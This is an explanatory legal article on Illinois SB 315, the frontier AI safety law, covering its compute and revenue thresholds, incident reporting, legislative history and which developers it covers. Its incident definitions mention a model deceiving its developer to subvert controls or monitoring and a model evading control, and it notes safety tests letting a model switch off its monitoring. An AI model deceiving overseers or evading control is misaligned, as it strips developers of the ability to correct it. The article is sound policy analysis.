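# Illinois SB 315: Who the Frontier AI Law Covers and When Its Duties Begin

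## What is Illinois SB 315 and how did it become law?

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, is a state law on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It applies to the companies that train those models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report certain dangerous incidents to the state. The largest must also publish a plan for managing severe risks and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it became Public Act 104-0538. Illinois was the third state to adopt a law of this kind, after California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual audit as the point where the Illinois law goes further than the other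 two.

### Foundation models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad set of data and designed for general output, so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not a foundation model, however large it is.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust its weights, the numbers that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The Act applies to models trained with more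 than 10^26 operations, roughly seventeen times as many.

Legislators count training operations to pick out the most capable models because capability itself is hard to define in a statute. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate compute from its own plans before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. The Act gives no reason for the choice, but SB 3312, the February 2026 bill from which it grew, comes closest to one. Section 20 of that bill would have had a state department review the definitions every year, with a preference for simple tests that developers could apply before training and outsiders could verify. Compute is simple and can be estimated before training, but it is harder to verify, since developers often keep the figure private and outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training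 run. It is also only a proxy for capability, because better training methods can produce a capable model with fewer operations.

### Catastrophic risk

Much of the Act depends on one definition. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that is both foreseeable and material, and that comes from the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model (a foundation model above the compute threshold). The risk must be that this activity will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size: either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

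- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions narrow the term considerably. Harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents does not count, whatever the total. The cyberattack route covers only unsupervised conduct by the model, so hackers who closely direct a model through an attack on a power grid seem to fall outside it. The weapons route has no such limit, so the definition covers a person who gets expert help from a model in making a nerve agent, provided the harm is large enough. Property includes intangible property, but Section 25 excludes any loss in the value of equity,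 so a fall in share prices does not count toward the billion dollars. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gives the property threshold as $1 million, but the enacted text sets it at $1 billion.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risk from information that a model outputs, if that information is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the Act, but a developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

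### Critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is something that might happen. A critical safety incident is an event that has happened and that a developer must report to the state. The Act lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the developer's systems, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
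- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A theft of model weights is reportable only if it injures at least one person, even if the thief now holds a complete copy of the model. Deception is the only item on the list that requires no harm. Without its exception for evaluations, a developer might have to report what safety researchers find in tests that deliberately give a model the chance to switch off its own monitoring. The same behaviour during ordinary work inside the company could be reportable if it also showed the increase in risk.

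### The Agency and the Attorney General

Two state bodies share the work under the Act. One is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single body that the Act calls the Agency. It must set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential one for large developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also registers the large developers, publishes a list of them and charges them for the cost of administering the Act. It designates any federal rules that a developer may follow in place of the Illinois ones. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, it must send the General Assembly and the Governor a report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the Act.

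The Agency must consult the office of Attorney General Kwame Raoul, the state's chief legal officer, on the reporting channels, the federal designations and the annual report. Developers send their incident reports to both the Agency and the Attorney General, and both must review them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main civil penalties, but the Agency can impose penalties for failing to register or pay the fees. Section 35 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities and counties have no role.

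### From SB 3312 to Public Act 104-0538

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) as SB 3312 on 3 February 2026. Its core definitions were the same as the final law's. The bill drew so heavily on California's SB 53 that a clause about federal reporting rules still referred to incident reports to "the State of California". In other ways it was milder than the final law. It gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the final law gives them 72 hours, and its section on safety frameworks did not require an audit. The bill also included a consortium, later dropped, to plan a public computing cluster called ILCompute.

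SB 3312 never reached a vote of the full Senate, but its text became law through another bill, SB 315. As Senator Don Harmon introduced it on 24 January 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) made technical changes to the short-title section of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, a lending law. Illinois legislators file many such placeholders, known as shell bills, so that they can use them for late proposals. SB 315 had already cleared a Senate committee and its second reading in March 2025 before going idle that April, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

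On 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced everything after the enacting clause of SB 315 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). She took over as chief sponsor the next day, filed a second complete replacement on 19 May, and added two further amendments on 20 and 21 May. On 21 May the Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5. The original bill, SB 3312, went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026).

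The House passed SB 315 on 27 May by 110 votes to none. Pritzker announced on social media that day that he would sign it, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026). Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, filed a motion to reconsider the vote on 27 May and withdrew it on 29 May. LegiScan's log lists the bill as having passed both houses on 29 May, which is why some accounts date the legislature's approval two days after the House vote. The General Assembly sent the bill to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

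Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in Chicago on Monday 6 July. Latham & Watkins (2026) give the date as 7 July, but ABC7 Chicago reported the signing on the 6th (*Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), and Dougherty, who photographed the ceremony, gives the same date.

### Who wanted the law, and who objected

Pritzker presented the Act as a substitute for federal legislation. At the signing he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar, and that many of them were captive to interests that profit from an unregulated industry. Edly-Allen made the same complaint about Congress. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement, she also spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" and said the law was not meant to stop innovation. Legislators also had a reason to copy California and New York closely. Dougherty reports that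 they estimated the three states hold about 20% of the national population but about 40% of the US AI market, enough for matching laws to work as a national standard.

Didech argued that the harms were already real, citing an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility and a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired. These examples support regulating AI in general better than they illustrate this law. The shooting does not obviously fit any of the three routes to catastrophic risk. The attack would fit only if the damage had been enormous and the model had either acted without meaningful human supervision or escaped control.

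Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known companies that the law regulates, both supported it. Anthropic had representatives at the signing, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, said the company had been the first AI lab to back the bill. OpenAI said it preferred federal leadership. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team told a Senate committee in April that the federal government had the resources and expertise to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help by adopting aligned frameworks. At the time, SB 315 contained no AI text, and SB 3312, the AI bill then before the Senate, did not require an annual audit.

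Industry objected mainly to the audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that the state would be asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, worried instead that an auditor may confirm that a company follows its own safety framework while the model remains risky to release. There is some support for both concerns in the enacted text. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the text names none specific to AI safety, as Linero feared. They must also judge compliance with the Act's framework section, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. The bill lost few votes over the dispute. The five senators who voted against it were all Republicans, but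 other Republicans in both chambers co-sponsored it.

The Act has two tiers of developer and two main start dates. A frontier developer is any non-governmental person or organisation that trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and it carries most of the duties. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under Section 99, although Dougherty gives 2028. Two of the heaviest duties on large developers, the safety framework and the annual audit, do not start until 1 January 2028 under Section 10.

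## Which AI models and developers does the law cover?

The Act covers developers that train, or start to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Revenue determines which of these developers have heavier duties, but not whether the Act covers them. A bank that pays to use Claude but trains no models is not a frontier developer, even if it relies heavily on Claude.

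### What counts as a frontier model

The Act covers a model only if it meets all three conditions for a foundation model: broad training data, generality of output and adaptability. A model trained only on protein sequences probably fails them. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are harder to classify, because they can depict almost anything but produce only video, and the Act doesn't define "generality". So far, the conditions exclude few models that the Act's compute threshold doesn't already exclude. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold. It found language models and a few video generators, but none in biology, audio or game-playing.

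The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the order the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California legislators had already taken up the number, and Illinois copied its definition of a frontier model from California's SB 53. The European Union set a lower threshold of 10^25.

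The Act counts integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part) equally, whatever their precision. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes the same convention in Epoch AI's estimates. Low-precision arithmetic therefore makes the threshold cheaper to reach without changing the count.

### How the operations add up

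As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight (or parameter) per token. The computer uses two to produce an output, multiplying the weight by an input and adding the result to a running total. It uses about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

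A model whose initial training run takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations falls 4% short of the 10^26 threshold. Its developer might then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. If this stage takes another 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The definition expressly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", so a developer that counts only the initial run could miss when its duties begin. The count for reinforcement learning should probably include the operations used to generate the attempts, since the Act counts the "computing for" that stage and not just the weight adjustments.

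Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula should count only these active parameters, as *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of such models, explains. This can decide whether a model falls under the Act. According to *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter article, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active parameters gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model over the threshold.

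A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips reached. One training stage in *Thomson* used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 operations. At the same speed per chip, 20,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in about 86 days.

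The Act does not prescribe either method or set a margin of error for models near the threshold. It also does not mention abandoned runs or small experiments, but the words "was trained using" suggest that only the computing used to train the model itself counts.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The words "initiates the training of" bring a developer under the Act before its model is finished. No model has used 10^26 operations on the first day of a run, so the phrase makes sense only if it refers to the planned total. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes California's definition, which explicitly covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois left those words out. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it a quarter of the way through would be a frontier developer in California,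 but in Illinois it could argue that it never trained a frontier model or began training one.

The two laws also differ in tense. California covers a person who "has trained" a frontier model, and Acheson and Epstein (2025), in *California SB 53*, a guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, conclude that a developer stays subject to the law for that model. The Illinois text uses "trains", so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and none since might claim that the law no longer covers it. That argument is weak because it would end the company's duty to report incidents while the public was still using the model.

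The Act defines "person" to include individuals, companies, trusts, associations and any other non-governmental organisation, with no exemption for charities or private universities. The definition also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so several laboratories that pool their computers for one training run could together be a single frontier developer. It excludes government bodies, so a federal agency could train a model of any size without becoming a frontier developer, and the same is probably true of a state university. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is a less clear case because the federal government owns it but a limited liability company runs it.

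### Fine-tuning another company's model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Suppose a retailer takes one that required 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^21 more to answer customers' questions. The fine-tuned model is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its total. It is unsettled whether fine-tuning it makes the retailer a frontier developer.

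Commentators have disagreed about the same point under SB 53. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the original compute seems to count. Airbnb heavily uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, and Curl suggests that fine-tuning it for customer service might technically make Airbnb a frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure. Acheson and Epstein likewise advise companies to estimate the cumulative compute of every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified.

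*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before that bill became law, takes the opposite view, that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no duties. It argues that the words "has used, or intends to use" refer only to a person's own computing power. A reader replied in the comments that the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run.

The newsletter's argument does not fully apply to Illinois, because Illinois dropped those words. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of "frontier model". If this phrase describes the retailer's own computing, 10^21 operations are far too few. An argument for this reading is that the phrase would otherwise be redundant, since every finished frontier model has by definition already passed the threshold.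 An argument against it is that the specifications include "the original training run" and do not require the same company to have carried it out.

Counting only a company's own computing would exempt the retailer, but it could also leave a model above the threshold with no developer responsible for it. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 9.6 × 10^25 model releases the weights, and a second company adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total exceeds 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that many itself, so neither would have any duties for the model. If the original run also counts, the second company is a frontier developer even though it did less than a tenth of the computing.

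SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed fine-tuning more precisely by giving it a separate threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The retailer would have been far below that threshold. Curl proposes another compromise for SB 53, counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. Illinois would have to amend the Act to adopt either rule.

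The problem may affect few companies for now. *The Gap Closes Again* describes V4-Pro as the largest open-weight model at its release, and a company that fine-tuned it would have to add about 9 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold. The problem will matter more once developers release open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute. A student trained from scratch is a new model, not a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's training run probably does not count towards the student's compute total. The Act does not mention distillation, although an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act did.

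A regulator might count the operations used to generate the teacher's examples for the student, but that would rarely change the result. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with 400 billion parameters that generates a trillion tokens uses 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the 10^26 threshold. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens adds 3 × 10^24, which brings the total to just under 4% of the threshold.

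The gap matters even for a company that is already a frontier developer, because it could train a frontier model, keep it in-house as a teacher, and sell only the student. The company would still owe the duties that apply to internal models, but it would not have to publish a transparency report on the student, the model the public uses. Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but concedes that tracing it would be difficult.

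### Unreleased models

A developer that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, even if the model is not for sale. It must therefore report a critical safety incident even if only its own staff use the model.

Release matters mainly for the transparency report, which is due when a developer deploys a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can let an outside laboratory test an unreleased model without triggering the report.

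### Developers outside Illinois

Section 18 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless it has registered with the Agency. A San Francisco company with subscribers in Chicago deploys its model "in part" in Illinois because it makes the model available there. The same is arguably true of a Chinese company if people in Illinois can download its model's weights. The section does not cover a model trained and used entirely outside Illinois.

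None of the Act's other duties on developers has this limit. Those duties most likely reach developers that offer their models in Illinois or work on them there, but the Attorney General would have a much weaker case against a developer with no users, staff or computers in the state. Illinois courts presume that a state statute has no effect outside the state unless its text clearly shows that intention, a rule the Illinois Supreme Court applied in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). The Attorney General could argue that legislators chose to limit only registration to Illinois and meant the other duties to apply to frontier developers wherever they work, but the missing limit is weak evidence of a clear intention.

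The distinction hardly matters for the large American companies, since they have customers in Illinois and a report on a public website serves every state. It matters more for foreign developers, because an Illinois court would need jurisdiction over the company, and the state might struggle to collect a penalty from one with no assets in the United States.

### How many models and developers are above the threshold

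There is no firm public count of the models and developers covered for late 2026, because the leading companies do not publish their training compute. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates can be off by a factor of up to 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate.

The best forecast is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), which extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of new models. Its central projection was about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 with slow investment and about 80 with rapid investment. Epoch AI counted a base model and the versions built on it as one model and left out models that companies never announce, so the number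 of frontier models under the Act could be higher.

The estimates for individual models are older and sparser:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Above |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably above |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI (China) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Below |
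| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Below |

The V4-Pro figure comes from the calculation above, and the rest are Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI labels its Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true value could be as low as 5 × 10^25. The companies have since released several newer models, so the table cannot show which companies are below the threshold today.

There are fewer developers than models, since one company may train several. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to California and EU rules. At least those four are likely to be frontier developers under the Illinois law too.

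It is harder to tell whether the law covers Chinese developers. Every Chinese model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was below 10^26 operations, as was V4-Pro. Chinese developers' limited access to computing explains much of this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenth of the world's capacity is still ample for a run of 10^26 operations, so a Chinese model may already have passed the threshold without a public estimate showing it.

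### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, that can produce frontier abilities without crossing a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or let a model do more computing on each question after training. The Act does not capture the last technique because it does not count operations performed in answering users' questions.

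Some evidence suggests that this concern is practical. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Their account gives no public estimate of the compute used to train GLM-5.3. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, its developer has no duties under the Illinois law for this model, including incident reporting.

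A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. By then, a model just above the threshold may be far behind the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating large AI companies as businesses rather than regulating individual models, because rules tied to a model's features may quickly become outdated. Illinois does this in part through its revenue test.

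*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the usual arguments for compute, that it tracks capability and is known early, and adds that outsiders can verify it. That last claim is hard to reconcile with compute estimates that may be wrong by a factor of 30.

A better defence of the threshold is that it works as a filter. The Act requires large developers to set their own tests for dangerous capabilities, rather than treating every model above 10^26 as dangerous, and it places much lighter duties on smaller developers. Covering a harmless model therefore imposes a fairly small burden. The defence is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, which is a worse mistake. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Incident reports and risk summaries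 from frontier developers might therefore give the state some warning before similar abilities spread, but they would not put any duty on the developer of a cheaper model that caught up.

Regular updates would reduce both kinds of error. LawAI argued in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a threshold may come to include too much, too little or both, and that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless someone pushes for them. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027. Illinois dropped the yearly review that SB 3312 had proposed. The Agency may recommend changes in its annual report, but the first report is not due until 2029, and only the General Assembly can change the threshold. If California changes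 its threshold before then, the two states' laws will no longer cover the same models.

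## When does a frontier developer count as large?

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in annual sales would become a large frontier developer on the day it began training a frontier model.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also let its safety staff report dangers without retaliation and tell them they have that right. A large frontier developer must also register with the Agency every year and pay a share of the Agency's costs. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports and send the Agency summaries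 of the risks from internal use of its models. It must run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff and must not make false or misleading statements about its frontier AI framework. From 2028, it must also publish and follow that framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) divides the main duties in the same way. The Act imposes the framework and registration duties only on large frontier developers. The opening summary of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) seems to extend them to all frontier developers, but the firm's more detailed discussion makes the limit clear. The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

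### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is what a company takes in before subtracting costs, so a company that loses money can still be large. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). Money from investors is not revenue. The revenue does not have to come from AI, as *More on SB 53* points out about California's identical test, and the Act does not limit it to sales in Illinois or the United States.

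The Act does not define "gross revenues", which could matter for a lab that sells through cloud companies. Many customers buy AI models through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, 金融界 reports. If customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through cloud companies that keep 20%, the lab's revenue is $600 million by the first method and $480 million by the second. The word "gross" fits the first method better, but the lab could argue that its audited accounts show $480 million.

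Sales between affiliates raise a similar problem. If a lab sells $300 million of services to a sister company, which resells them for $350 million, adding the two companies' revenues gives $650 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within a group, would show $350 million. The Act refers only to revenue that the lab and its affiliates had "collectively" and doesn't specify which method to use.

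The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab with no sales in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become large until 1 January 2028. Companies whose financial year ends in June will have to recalculate their revenue for January to December.

### Affiliates and control

An affiliate is a person or organisation that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies all qualify. If a conglomerate owns a lab outright, the whole group's revenue counts, including revenue from businesses unrelated to AI. The duties still fall on the lab, so a parent that trains no models does not have to write a safety framework just because its revenue made the lab large.

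The Act does not define "control" either. Its definition of an affiliate closely follows the one in Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act of 1933. That rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means, and an Illinois court might borrow that meaning. A shareholder with 51% of the votes would then normally have control, and a passive one with 5% would not. In between, control would depend on facts such as who appoints the directors and who can veto the budget.

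Owning a large stake in Anthropic does not necessarily bring control of it. When its shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, but none of that stock carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders organised holds 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. The special shares that give them this power have no economic rights.

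Amazon and Google are therefore probably not Anthropic's affiliates. The best counter-argument is that their commercial ties give them bargaining power over Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over the next several years, and cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But a powerful supplier does not usually direct its customer's management. Anthropic counts as large on its own revenue either way, but for a lab with $50 million in sales and a similar investor, affiliation would decide whether the lab is large.

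Common control can extend beyond a company's own corporate group. The Act's definition of "person" includes individuals, so if one individual controls both a small lab and a large retailer, the retailer's revenue counts toward the lab's total. The same is true if an investment fund controls both. The Agency may not discover these links on its own, because a developer lists its major owners in a disclosure statement that it files only if it already considers itself large.

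### Three worked cases

Suppose a lab has $300 million in revenue and its parent company has $40 billion. The total is $40.3 billion, about 80 times the threshold, so the lab is large. If that company instead owned only 20% of the lab and did not control it, only the lab's own $300 million would count, which is below the threshold. If the parent sold the lab in March 2027, the text would support two readings. The lab could argue that the parent is no longer one of "its affiliates", so the parent's 2026 revenue no longer counts. The Attorney General could reply that the two were affiliates in 2026, the year the test measures.

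A second lab has raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and earned $20 million from a small pilot project. At the 2024 cost of about $155 million per 10^26 operations, the training run would have used less than a tenth of the $5 billion. The lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a framework or an auditor and does not have to register. If it keeps the model in-house, it does not have to publish a transparency report either.

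The third company has no affiliates, and its revenue falls from $600 million in 2026 to $450 million in 2027. It is large throughout 2027, because only its 2026 revenue counts that year. It stops being large on 1 January 2028, the day the framework and audit duties begin, so neither duty ever applies to it. If its revenue fell the same way a year later, the company would be large in 2028 and would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It would stop being large in 2029.

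The Act has no rule for a company that stops counting as large because its sales fall. Such a company could probably stop updating its framework, since that duty falls on "a large frontier developer". But the Act also requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and that requirement would achieve little if one bad year of sales ended it.

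### Which companies are probably large

Revenue in 2026 determines which companies count as large when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest companies' training compute is often uncertain, though their revenue is not. Every entry in the last column is therefore an inference from public information, not an official finding.

| Company | Revenue above $500 million? | Model above 10^26 operations? | Large frontier developer? |
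|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Very likely | Clearly |
| Anthropic | Yes | Very likely | Clearly |
| Google | Yes | Very likely | Clearly |
| xAI | Very likely, with affiliates | Yes, by outside estimates | Probably |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Unclear | Uncertain |
| Alibaba | Yes | Undisclosed | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Not V4-Pro, by estimate | Uncertain |

OpenAI told investors it had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic reported $17 billion for the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Each company's revenue for that quarter alone was many times the annual threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Wharton's *Developments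 in Accountable AI* names the same three companies as typical targets of California's test.

xAI's compute is clearer than its revenue. Its Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. *SB 53 FAQs* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only developers known to meet both the compute and revenue tests. California's draft set the revenue line at $100 million at the time, so the listing does not show that xAI alone earns $500 million. But Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in revenue, and the affiliate rule would add that revenue to xAI's total.

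Amazon, Meta and Microsoft far exceed the revenue threshold and train their own models, but it is unclear whether any of those models has passed 10^26 operations. Even if Amazon's stake in Anthropic amounted to control, it could not make Amazon a frontier developer, because the affiliate rule combines only revenue, not training compute. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the law is likely to cover only a handful of the largest developers today, which is consistent with the table.

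### The argument over a revenue test

The $500 million figure comes from California's SB 53. Legislators there first added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They later raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a second Assembly analysis. The Illinois Act does not adjust the figure for inflation.

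The main argument for a revenue test is that revenue shows whether a company can afford the lawyers and auditors it needs to comply. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make this case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. They argue that compute and training cost are worse guides to a company's size, because a small team may spend most of its investors' money on a single model. Training costs are also hard to assign when one company builds on another's model. The argument for a revenue test is stronger in Illinois than in California, because Illinois requires an annual audit, and much of an audit's cost probably doesn't depend on the developer's revenue.

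Appenzeller and Perault warn that a revenue threshold can still be low enough to catch startups that are just bringing a product to market. They say a $100 billion threshold, proposed in Texas, would probably separate startups from larger companies. That threshold would cover Google, through Alphabet's revenue, but exempt Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan's figures imply that Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need another $67 billion in the last three to reach $100 billion, and OpenAI would need even more.

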